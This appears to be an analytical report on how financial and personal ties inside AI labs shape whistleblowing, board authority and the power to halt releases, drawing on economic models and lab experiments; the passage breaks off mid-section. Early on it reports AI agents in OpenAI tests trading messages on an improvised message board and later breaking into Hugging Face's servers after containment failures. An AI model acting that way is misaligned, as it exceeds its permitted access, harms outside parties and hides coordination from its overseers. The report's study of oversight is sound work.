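# Personal loyalty and financial ties inside AI labs: their effects on whistleblowing, board authority and the power to stop a release

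## How AI labs check themselves, and what ties their staff to their leaders

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. At least 725 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board took him back, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). He returned five days after his removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

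AI labs, meaning OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors, still decide for themselves much of what happens before a new AI system reaches the public, including how to test it, how much risk to accept and when to release it. Laws and outside evaluators now cover part of this. The rest depends on internal checks, which are people, bodies or rules inside a company that can question, expose or block its leaders' decisions. Many of the people who operate these checks own shares in the company, and some are related to its leaders or have worked with them for a decade.

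### Three checks and what they need

Staff usually see trouble first, so the most basic check is whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. An employee who sees something dangerous must also recognise the danger. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's move away from full nonprofit control, reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI team saw AI agents from separate test environments trading messages on an improvised message board, but nobody understood what it meant. The coalition says that in July, agents from OpenAI's tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

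An employee who recognises a danger needs to report it to someone who will act on it and who does not answer to the person at fault. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients, with secure and perhaps anonymous channels to reach them. According to the report, existing legal protections tend to apply only when the whistleblower raises a topic the law covers and follows the established procedure.

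The second check is a board of directors that can dismiss the chief executive. In 2026 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, took the company to trial over its shift toward profit. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's lawyers as an expert witness, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board, and that the board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. But directors learn about the company largely from the executives they oversee, and their oversight can fail as a result. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who removed Sam Altman, testified that they had come to doubt what he was telling them. Altman rejected that portrayal and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam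 Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. A dismissal can also fail if the staff oppose it, as it did in 2023, when OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove Altman but the staff would not work under the new leadership.

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a training run (the long computation that produces a model), a test or a release, even if executives object. OpenAI gives a version of this power to its Safety and Security Committee, a board committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Fortune (2025) described it in November as a four-person panel that could halt the release of systems it found unsafe. The committee's independence has depended heavily on who sits on it. When OpenAI (2024) announced the first version, Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI later turned it into an independent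 oversight committee without him and gave it authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

Company leaders still brief the committee on safety tests. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff, and could not establish whether anyone had told them about the containment failures that came before the Hugging Face break-in. Kolter testified, however, that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. The committee therefore has enough power for executives to go along with its requests, but two undisputed delays cannot show whether that power would hold if an executive refused.

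It is also hard for an auditor to be both well informed and independent. Someone who has spent years inside a lab knows where to look but has friends and shares there, while an outsider without those ties may not get to see the code. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this as a staffing problem and explores arrangements that protect a lab's secrets while keeping its auditors independent.

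### The ties

Financial ties are the easiest to measure. SEC (2024), a glossary from the American securities regulator, defines equity as an ownership interest in a company. For lab employees, it means shares, options or similar units that make their wealth depend on the company's value.

Employees come to own this equity over time, on a schedule called vesting. The first date on which any of it becomes theirs is called the cliff. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes a common start-up pattern in which nothing vests for a year, then a quarter of the package vests at once. Suppose an employee has a four-year grant worth $4 million. An employee who leaves after eleven months gets nothing, while staying one more month brings $1 million. After two years half the grant is still unvested, so leaving costs $2 million at the original share price, or $6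 million if the price has tripled. The cost of leaving therefore rises with the company's success, which is also when its systems are likely to be most powerful.

Equity terms differ between labs and change quickly. OpenAI dropped its vesting cliff in December 2025, so new staff start earning equity on their first day. At Anthropic the wait was six months when Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI. He had been there for four months, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his equity vested. OpenAI once required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to keep equity that had already vested. It dropped the policy after an outcry in May 2024, according to The Information.

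Shares in a private company are hard to sell because buyers are few and the law restricts resale. Labs get round this with tender offers, which NASPP's *What Is a Tender Offer?* (2024) describes as events in which several sellers, including employees, may sell shares at a set price to investors or to the company itself. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*, drawing on reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI completed at least eight share sales in five years and delivered more than $9 billion to its staff. A researcher can afford to lose a job after selling several million dollars' worth of shares, but anyone still waiting for the next sale has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that organises it.

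People with rent or a mortgage to pay hesitate to risk their salary. For an employee on an employer-sponsored work visa, dismissal can also threaten the right to stay in the country. Two researchers with the same shares and the same worry about a model may therefore face very different risks if they report it.

Other ties come from family and past work together. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the brother of its president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, joined the staff to work on the company's responsible scaling policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) counted three close family members in influential roles at Anthropic. People may find it painful to rule against a relative. Yet personal ties also carry information that official channels miss. Helen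 Toner, another of the directors who removed Altman, testified that the decision began partly with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, confiding his worries. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported evidence from the same trial that Shivon Zilis, who had close ties to Musk, passed information between him and OpenAI's leaders for years.

Belief in a lab's mission also ties employees to it, and many took their jobs because of that mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company's aim of benefiting humanity had attracted her. She left after the company dissolved her team, and she said it would be hard to achieve the mission without the team's work.

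Where such ties overlap, they can form a loyalty network, a group of people in or around a company who have personal or financial reasons to back one another. A network can form without anyone planning it, and it can matter even where the formal rules look strong. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, a majority of the board is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to have no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. On that reading, the trust's power depends partly on whose side the employees would take.

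Directors may also feel indebted to a chief executive for their seats if they joined the board after that executive took office. Such directors are called co-opted. The label is crude because it depends only on when a director joined. *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (Axios, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit in September 2026. He meets the definition, but so would a harsh critic of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who joined that month. The appointment date is a reason to examine a director's independence, but it doesn't establish how the director will vote.

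### Loyal to whom?

Loyalty in a lab can mean attachment to a particular leader, to colleagues, to the company or to the mission. When there is no crisis, all four lead people to act in much the same way, so staff may not know which is their strongest.

Sutskever's behaviour in 2023 shows the difference between loyalty to OpenAI and loyalty to Altman. He wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and helped to remove him, then signed the letter asking for his return. He had lost confidence in Altman, but testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. A count of signatures would not distinguish him from Altman's closest friends.

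In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said that they had broken rules on sensitive information, that the decision had nothing to do with speaking out, and that its work requires a high degree of trust. Both sides could say that they were serving the company's mission. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired earlier, says that before his dismissal interviewers asked him about the "loyalty" to the company of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, relays this account, which rests on Aschenbrenner's recollection alone, and takes it as a sign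 that OpenAI treated raising concerns as a threat.

Loyalty to colleagues may keep an engineer from reporting a teammate's mistake, but it may also protect a dissenter. Several of Coxon's former colleagues, for example, publicly endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. Devotion to a mission can also discourage speaking up, because someone who thinks the world is safer if their own lab reaches powerful AI first has a principled reason to keep quiet about its faults. Coxon described something similar, a sometimes excessive fear of OpenAI and China that can help to justify pressing ahead.

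### Two expectations and the evidence for them

One expectation is that personal and financial ties will lead employees with large unvested holdings to keep their worries to themselves, directors to go easy on the executive who brought them in, and committees to find reasons to let valuable releases through. Shared rewards may make this worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared the reward, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in a lab's market value could be such a reward.

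Trust, wealth and scarce skills may instead make it easier for people to object. A researcher whom every competitor wants to hire has little to fear from dismissal, and an old friend can tell a chief executive what a stranger would not dare to say. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers, some with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, who openly challenge their executives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and employees say they helped to push the company towards supporting regulation. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the company's view of its own technology drives its policy. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such changes came from staff pressure or from leaders changing their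 minds.

Employees also will not necessarily use their power to support internal checks. The threat of mass departure gives researchers a hearing in 2026, but the same threat defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

If ties mainly silence staff, objections should come from people who have left or have little at stake, and should be rarer among those with the most unvested equity and the closest friendships with leaders. If ties mainly embolden staff, the loudest critics should be senior insiders who have already sold some shares. Coxon doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because he gave up his Anthropic equity before it vested but still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

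No single kind of evidence can decide between them. Theory can explain why a tie might silence someone or embolden them, but not how often either happens. In laboratory experiments, researchers can assign ties to some participants at random, so that a difference in behaviour has a clear cause. But the sums are small, and people who met that afternoon are a poor substitute for friends of ten years. Records of other companies cover many real fortunes and boards, but those ties do not arise at random. For example, a chief executive may keep both the job and the board's loyalty because they are good at the job.

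Evidence from the labs themselves is more direct, but there is much less of it. Their charters, contracts and filings establish who holds a power on paper, not whether anyone would dare to use it. Open letters show who dissented publicly and how many did, though a missing name may mean disagreement, fear or absence, and a signature may partly reflect colleagues' influence. Reports of particular crises are the only direct view of a lab's checks under strain. They are few, and most of the witnesses have money or a reputation at stake. These reports also leave out cases in which a check worked quietly, because a problem that an employee raises and a manager soon fixes rarely reaches the press.

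## Theories of loyalty, dissent and the cost of speaking up

### Leaving, objecting and staying quiet

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) by the economist Albert Hirschman. He argued that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit, and political scientists had mostly studied voice. Hirschman examined how the two affect each other. He thought that easy exit often weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality would complain most effectively but are also the first to leave.

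Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean a special attachment to an organization that makes someone slower to leave than their alternatives would justify. A researcher may think that a competitor takes safety more seriously but stay because she is attached to her own lab, which gives her a reason to try to reform it. But loyalty helps make speaking up effective most when leaving remains possible, since managers can safely ignore a critic who will never leave.

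William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder modeled this argument as a game in 2017. A government has taken a benefit from a citizen, who can leave, accept the loss or protest, which takes effort or carries risk. The government gives the benefit back after a protest only if the citizen would otherwise leave and the citizen's continued support is worth more to it than the benefit. A researcher with good job offers therefore has influence only if the lab needs her. The game also implies that powerful people may rarely protest, because a government that foresees the outcome will not take the benefit from them. A lab's staff could therefore be silent because they are afraid, or because its leaders already avoid decisions that would make them leave.

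Hirschman also described how loyalty suppresses voice. People who gave up a lot to join an organisation may avoid noticing its faults, at least for a while. Others stay because they expect the organisation to do harm that would reach them even if they left, and they hope to prevent the worst from inside. The worse things get, the stronger that reason becomes, so they never act on their threat to resign. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues gave them a recognised role as doubters, which eased the doubters' consciences and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. A safety researcher who stays because a less careful person would take the job could end up in the same position.

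### When attached members dissent

In 2008, the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed the normative conflict model to predict how people respond to a group's norms, the shared expectations about how its members behave. Their response depends on how strongly they identify with the group and whether they see a conflict between its norms and another standard that matters to them. Strongly attached members conform willingly when they see no conflict, but become likely to challenge a norm if they come to believe it is harming the group. Weakly attached members who see the same harm tend to drift away, because they have less reason to challenge the norm for the group's sake.

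Suppose two engineers think their lab is rushing its safety tests. One sees the lab as just an employer and starts answering recruiters' emails. The other has worked there for eight years and thinks the rush will ruin the lab, so she objects at the next meeting. A manager would be wrong to take her objection as a sign of weak commitment.

The model does not predict that attached people will object to every kind of harm. *Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) found that strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals. Much of the danger from AI labs' systems falls on outsiders, so staff who identify only with the company may feel little conflict over a release that endangers the public and makes the company richer, while staff who identify with a mission of protecting the public would feel much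 more. The evidence from ordinary workplaces is also mixed, and some studies have found that attachment makes no difference to well-meant rule-breaking, or reduces it.

Groups often vilify members who break their norms as traitors, or dismiss them as people who no longer care, according to *Redefining Loyalty* (2026). The punishment may depend on who else holds the dissenter's view. In experiments described in *Social Identity and Dissent*, left- and right-leaning Israelis punished a member of their own camp more heavily for departing from its norms in the direction of the opposing camp. Participants who identified most strongly with their camp were especially harsh. If lab staff behave similarly, they will punish an engineer more heavily when the warning matches a rival's public criticism. Attachment to a group may therefore make some members more willing to object and others more willing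 to punish them.

### Rewards for agreeing

In economic models, staff can hide what they know even if they feel no loyalty to anyone. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this behaviour to how firms judge work they cannot measure objectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a basic version in which a boss has a rough guess of some quantity and an employee can produce a better estimate by working hard. The boss cannot observe the effort and may never learn the true answer, so he rewards the employee for coming close to his own guess. This encourages effort because the boss's guess is centred on the truth, so a more accurate estimate will, on average, be closer to it.

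The problem arises when the employee has some idea of what the boss thinks. Suppose an employee's tests suggest a 10% chance that a model will cause serious harm, and the employee suspects that the boss's guess is 2%. An honest report would differ from that guess by eight percentage points, while a report of 4% would differ by only two. If the employee reports 4%, the boss takes it as independent support, although the employee partly based it on the boss's own guess. Friendship can make this worse, even if neither friend intends to deceive the other, because a friend is better at predicting what the boss believes.

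Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that the firm has to choose. They constructed "integrity contracts", under which the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. Their result implies that the yes-man problem comes from particular contracts and that better ones could fix it. How much this helps AI labs depends on whether managers can write and keep to such contracts when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

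Paying employees in shares avoids one part of Prendergast's problem, because the shares' value does not depend directly on a manager's opinion. The problem returns if a manager also recommends promotions or decides who receives more shares.

People can also gain from disagreeing. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, modelled people who know how accurate their own information is when others do not. Such a person may defy an instruction in order to look talented, because others would expect someone with poor information to follow it. An objection may therefore be insincere, and a lab that celebrated its dissenters might get more dissent without better information.

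### Staff who can resist the boss

Subordinates can restrain a leader without any formal veto, because the leader needs them to carry out decisions. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a decision maker who has information about which project will work and an implementer who has to execute it, each with a preferred project. If they prefer the same project, the decision maker can ignore the evidence and still get willing work, but if their preferences differ, the decision maker has to consider the implementer's loss of enthusiasm.

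In a made-up example of the mechanism, a chief executive chooses between a quick launch and a slow one, and gains 12 if a quick launch succeeds or 8 if a slow one does. Only the chief executive sees the evidence, which is equally likely to favour either option. Staff work at 90% effort on the option they like and 60% on the other. If the evidence favours the chosen option, its chance of success equals the staff's effort on it. Otherwise, the chance is half their effort.

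In the first case, staff share the chief executive's preference for quick launches. If the evidence favours the slow launch, the quick one has a 45% chance of success, which is worth 5.4 to the chief executive, while the slow one has a 60% chance, worth 4.8. The chief executive therefore launches quickly whatever the evidence, and succeeds 67.5% of the time on average.

Now suppose the staff prefer slow launches. When the evidence favours a slow launch, the quick launch is worth 3.6 to the chief executive and the slow one 7.2. When the evidence favours a quick launch, these values are reversed. The chief executive now follows the evidence in both cases, and the success rate rises to 75%. The staff can also trust an order to launch quickly, because this chief executive would give it only with good evidence. In the model of Landier and colleagues, that credibility is a second benefit of dissent,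 and the drawback is that people are less motivated when they have to work on projects they dislike.

In the example, the chief executive gains 8.1 on average with like-minded staff and 7.2 with dissenting staff. A leader may therefore prefer a loyal team even though the organisation does better with a sceptical one.

In an earlier paper, *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005) reported that firms were more profitable when more of their top executives had joined before the chief executive. They also applied their model to a bank, where a trader chooses an investment and a risk manager can refuse to approve it, and asked when this independent check fails. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a job similar to the risk manager's.

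Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin gave another reason for choosing loyal aides in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a dictator's enemies may approach his vizier, or chief minister, with a plot. A competent vizier can tell which plots are likely to succeed, so betrayal is less risky for him than for a less able one. Dictators, especially weak ones, may therefore hire mediocre people. Gehlbach, who has worked on a related theory, describes theirs as the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence.

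The model fits companies only loosely. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the model's creators, calls it a toy model that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. A chief executive can dismiss a disloyal colleague but not execute one, and a lab that hired mediocre researchers would soon fall behind. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) comes closer to a lab's situation. In its model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, and their prospects outside the dictator's service affect that choice. Researchers with scarce skills may therefore be harder to control, and the lab's need for those skills makes it hard to replace them with more obedient people.

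### The case for a friendly board

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira made the main argument that it can help to have directors who are friendly with the chief executive. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and much of the information it needs for both jobs comes from them. Sharing that information gets the chief executive better advice, but also gives directors what they need to interfere. A chief executive who expects tough monitoring will therefore tell the board less. A friendlier board may hear more, and sometimes serves shareholders better for that reason.

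Suppose that a lab has 100 serious problems. Its chief executive tells a stern board about 20 of them, and the board acts on 90% of those, or 18. A moderately friendly board hears about 80 and acts on half, or 40. A board of devoted friends hears about all 100 and acts on 10. With these invented numbers, some friendliness more than doubles the number of problems the board acts on, but too much reduces it below the stern board's 18.

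The argument depends on the chief executive controlling what the directors learn. If staff can report to the board directly, or auditors can inspect the work, the board no longer has to be lenient to get information. Adams and Ferreira also considered separating the board's advising and monitoring roles, so that a chief executive could confide in advisers without informing the monitors. For an AI lab, that separation might improve the advice but leave the monitors unaware of the most dangerous facts unless they had their own sources.

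Wanting other board seats can make a director either tougher on managers or more agreeable to them. A reputation for toughness helps a director win another seat if most boards protect shareholders, but a reputation for being agreeable may help more if managers control most boards.

### What it costs to speak

These theories place loyalty on both sides of an employee's decision. It can make a person care more about stopping a mistake and also make the fight more painful. A simple inequality helps to separate these effects. A person speaks up if

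**p × B > q × (U + C) + S**

Here p is the chance that speaking up changes the decision, and B is the value the person places on changing it, measured by the most they would pay to do so. The chance of dismissal is q, U is the unvested equity the person would lose if dismissed, and C is the damage to their career. S is the social harm, such as lost friendships, that the person suffers whether or not the company dismisses them.

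Suppose a researcher wants to object to a release. She thinks she has a 10% chance of changing the decision and a 10% chance of losing her job. Changing the decision is worth $3 million to her. Dismissal would cost her $500,000 in career prospects, and she puts the social cost at $50,000. Her only unvested equity, worth $3 million, vests next month.

A second researcher has the same $3 million of unvested equity and the same chances, but has already sold shares worth $30 million. An extra dollar matters less to him, so he would give up three times as much money as the first researcher to change the decision or to keep a friend. His B is therefore $9 million and his S is $150,000.

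| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| First researcher, before vesting | $300,000 | $400,000 | Stays quiet |
| First researcher, after vesting | $300,000 | $100,000 | Speaks |
| Second researcher, already wealthy | $900,000 | $500,000 | Speaks |

Before her shares vest, the first researcher stays quiet if she puts the chance of dismissal above about 7%. After they vest, she stays quiet only if she puts it above 50%, even though her view of the release and her courage are unchanged. Vesting dates can also delay an objection, since she could wait a month and then speak up. That delay does no harm if the release is a year away, but it makes her objection useless if the release is next week.

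The second researcher's wealth makes it easier for him to speak up because most of it is already in cash. If he had $20 million of unvested equity instead of $3 million, his expected cost would be $2.2 million and he would stay quiet. A rich employee may therefore be unusually free to speak or unusually constrained, and we can't tell which from an estimate of their total wealth.

Dismissal may not take away an employee's vested shares, but if the employee has not sold them, delaying a profitable release could reduce their value. This lowers B in the inequality, because the employee's own losses offset some of what they would gain from a safer decision. An employee who believes that a disaster would destroy the company has the opposite incentive, and may want the delay partly to protect those shares.

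Packer's attached dissenter has a high B because she thinks the group is harming itself, but she may also have a high S because her colleagues are her friends. Prendergast's employee fears losing a bonus or promotion long before dismissal, so a fuller calculation would include those smaller punishments. It would also include exit, since an employee with a good offer elsewhere can threaten to leave first.

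The social cost of speaking up can even be negative. Hirschman had assumed that voice takes time, effort and sometimes money, but in a later essay, *Exit Voice and Loyalty*, he discussed situations in which that cost becomes a benefit. People may enjoy campaigning for something they believe in, or take pride in it. An employee who feels this way may speak up with almost no chance of success, so others can infer little from that decision about whether the objection is likely to work.

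Companies can change how risky it is to speak up. Argyres and Mui, in *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, modelled rules for internal argument using game theory. They found that balanced rules based on logic could change how members weigh whether to speak, giving the organisation more useful information while limiting opportunistic objections. If everyone must answer an objection on its merits, for example, a critic has less reason to fear a personal attack. Anonymous reporting lowers the chance of being fired, but it may also lower the chance of success if managers find an unnamed warning easier to ignore or cannot ask its author for details.

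### From a few signatures to nearly everyone

The chances of success and dismissal also depend on how many others speak up. If half the staff object alongside the first researcher, the company can hardly dismiss them all. Suppose this cuts her risk of dismissal from 10% to 2%. Even before her shares vest, her expected cost falls from $400,000 to $120,000, so she joins them.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied decisions of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds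 are almost identical, but an observer would probably describe one as violent and the other as peaceful.

A staff letter can spread in the same way. Imagine a company with 100 employees, all of whom can see how many have signed:

| Employees | Signatures they wait for | Total after they sign |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 30 | 35 | 65 |
| 25 | 65 | 90 |
| 10 | Never sign | 90 |

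Only five people would have signed the letter alone, but it ends with 90 names. If each of the ten people in the second group waited for six signatures instead of five, the letter would stop at five names, although hardly anyone's opinion of its demand would have changed.

The final count can also greatly overstate how many signers privately agree. Suppose that the first 35 signers believe in the demand, while the other 55 are indifferent or mildly opposed and join because signing has become safe and a missing name would be noticed. In a secret ballot, the demand would get 35 votes, even though 90 people signed the letter. Some may also sign to avert something worse, as Ilya Sutskever testified that he did at OpenAI in 2023. When a letter stalls at five names, the count understates support, because 30 employees who agree with it have stayed silent.

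Personal ties affect where such a letter stops. Granovetter considered what happens if people give more weight to their friends than to strangers. In the stalled version, suppose that one of the ten people waiting for six signatures has a friend among the first five and counts that friend twice. That person counts six signatures and signs, which brings the real total to six. The other nine then sign, and the letter goes on to reach 90 signatures. A well-connected group of friends can therefore set off a much larger movement, either to restrain a leader or to rescue one.

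The same number of signatures may reflect different levels of conviction, depending on whether it is riskier to sign or to refuse. Early signers of a letter against a powerful chief executive risk their jobs, so their signatures are fairly good evidence of conviction. If a dismissed chief executive seems likely to return, refusing to sign a letter of support may be the greater risk, so even early signatures are weaker evidence of what people privately think.

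## Laboratory experiments on loyalty and reporting

People tend to overestimate how readily they would report wrongdoing. Fischer and Gollwitzer's *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (2023) describes an experiment that Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published in 2012. An experimenter told students that a pilot study on sensory deprivation had caused panic and hallucinations, then asked them to recommend it to fellow students as "exciting" without mentioning those effects. The students could alert the local ethics committee by leaving a note in a postbox on the wall.

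About 77% of the 149 students wrote the recommendation, 14% refused and 9% reported the request. When the researchers described the same situation to 138 other students, 65% predicted that they would report it and only 4% that they would comply.

Many studies of whistleblowing rely on people's predictions of what they would do. Fischer and Gollwitzer compared two studies of each main type and found reporting rates above 60% when people imagined a scenario, but below 40% when they faced a staged situation or played a game for real money. The studies also differed in other ways, so people overestimating their willingness to report may not explain the whole gap. Still, an AI lab that asks its staff whether they would report a dangerous model should expect the answers to overstate how many would.

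### Friends, family and strangers

People say they are less willing to report someone they are close to. In one study in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013), 83 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The average rating was 5.32 if the offender was a stranger, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close relative. Participants were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks.

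Those ratings could reflect affection, fear of a family row or many other things. To test the effect of loyalty as a value, the researchers randomly assigned 142 other people to write short essays on why it is more important to be fair than loyal, or the reverse. Everyone then rated how willing they would be to report the same offences. Willingness averaged 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen fairness writer would be more willing to report than a randomly chosen loyalty writer about 63% of the time.

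The essays mattered most for close relationships. Willingness to report a relative averaged 4.44 after the fairness essays and 3.56 after the loyalty essays. For strangers the averages were 5.48 and 5.37, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Waytz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 people, presenting the essays and the ratings as separate studies to make participants less likely to guess the purpose. The overall difference shrank to 0.36 standard deviations.

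Neither experiment had a control group that wrote about a neutral topic, so the results can't show whether thinking about fairness made people more willing to report, thinking about loyalty made them less willing, or both.

Waytz and colleagues also tried to measure behaviour. They had 157 people write about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then showed them careless work, supposedly by the previous participant. Those who had written about fairness were 0.37 standard deviations more inclined than those who had written about loyalty to recommend blocking that person from future studies and to say the person had broken the rules. Fischer and Gollwitzer argue that the offence was too mild to count as immoral, and that the questions measured punishment or reporting on a peer more than whistleblowing.

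The team also asked 135 people about real decisions they had made on whether to report someone. Those who had reported said that fairness had driven them more than loyalty, and those who had stayed silent said the opposite. People gave these accounts after the event, and some who stayed silent may have cited loyalty because it is more comfortable to admit than fear.

In a 2013 article for The New York Times, Waytz and colleagues acknowledged that a five-minute writing task would not cause government contractors to leak secrets. They suggested presenting whistleblowing as an act of "larger loyalty" to the greater good. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) similarly argue that a potential whistleblower often must choose between loyalties as well as between loyalty and fairness. In their account, drawing employees' attention to the wider groups they belong to may make reporting easier.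 An AI researcher who thinks of herself mainly as a member of her team may therefore decide differently from one who thinks of herself as a member of the public, even if both are equally loyal.

Loyalty might also make people more honest. *Blind loyalty?* (Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman, 2016) reported nine studies in which people reminded of loyalty, or more loyal to their fraternities and study groups, generally cheated less, but cheated more under strong competition. That would be an important result for AI labs, which compete fiercely. However, Harvard concluded that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in connection with four other papers, and it revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denied falsifying data. Her former collaborators began checking the rest of her joint work, which ran to 138 studies. Harvard's findings don't establish whether the data in *Blind loyalty?* are sound,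 so its results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

### How groups treat members who report

A person who reports a colleague usually has to go on working with other people who know about it. Reuben and Stephenson (2012), in *Nobody likes a rat*, modeled this situation in a game. They divided 192 students into societies of 12, whose members started the game in groups of three. In each of nine rounds, the computer gave every player a random sum of up to $2, and the player could claim to have received more. Members of a group saw one another's true and claimed earnings. Any of them could report the group, with no fee or reward for doing so. After a report, every member who had lied lost three times the amount they had overstated.

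After the third and sixth rounds, the computer removed one member from each full group. In half the societies, it reassigned these players at random. In the other half, a player could join a group only if all its current members agreed, and they knew whether the player had reported anyone. Players whom every group rejected earned nothing for the next three rounds.

Players who saw someone lie reported it 32% of the time under random assignment but 17% of the time when groups chose their members. Letting groups choose also reduced the share of lies that led to a penalty from 56% to 24%, and players lied in 53% of rounds, up from 35%. They lied more even in the first three rounds, before any vote, apparently because they expected the votes to protect them.

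Members vetoed 70% of the players who had reported someone and 48% of those who had not. Even members who had never lied were more likely to reject reporters. Members vetoed players with suspiciously high claims only 30% of the time, compared with 67% for everyone else. From the fourth round on, a fifth of the groups that chose their members consisted of people who lied every time, while no such group formed under random assignment.

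A chilling effect, in which people keep quiet for fear of what happens to those who speak, only partly explains this. Reuben and Stephenson found that honest players were about as willing to report a lie of a given size under either system. But when groups chose their members, honest players were grouped with liars less often, and liars rarely reported one another because they would have had to pay the penalty too. An AI lab could lose its internal critics in the same way, without frightening anyone, if each team recruited people who were comfortable with how it already worked. Staff who had approved a risky decision themselves would also have a reason not to expose it.

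Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest players may have rejected reporters because they expected to be tempted to lie later, or because they disliked people who seemed self-righteous. The rules also encouraged exclusion, since two liars who kept a third player out could each claim 225 points a round, while honest players in a full group averaged 150. The players were anonymous and had no friendships to protect, so the experiment is better evidence about the power to choose one's colleagues than about affection for them.

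### Money and public approval

The lies in that game cost other players nothing. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) studied employees whose own firm profits by harming outsiders. Their 471 participants were students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some formed firms of one manager and two employees, and six in each session played members of the public.

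The researchers first tried to create loyalty inside each firm. Its three members did sums and guessed which of two artists had painted various pictures, and each earned money for every question that at least one of them got right. Afterwards they cooperated slightly better than members of the public, who had earned money only for their own answers.

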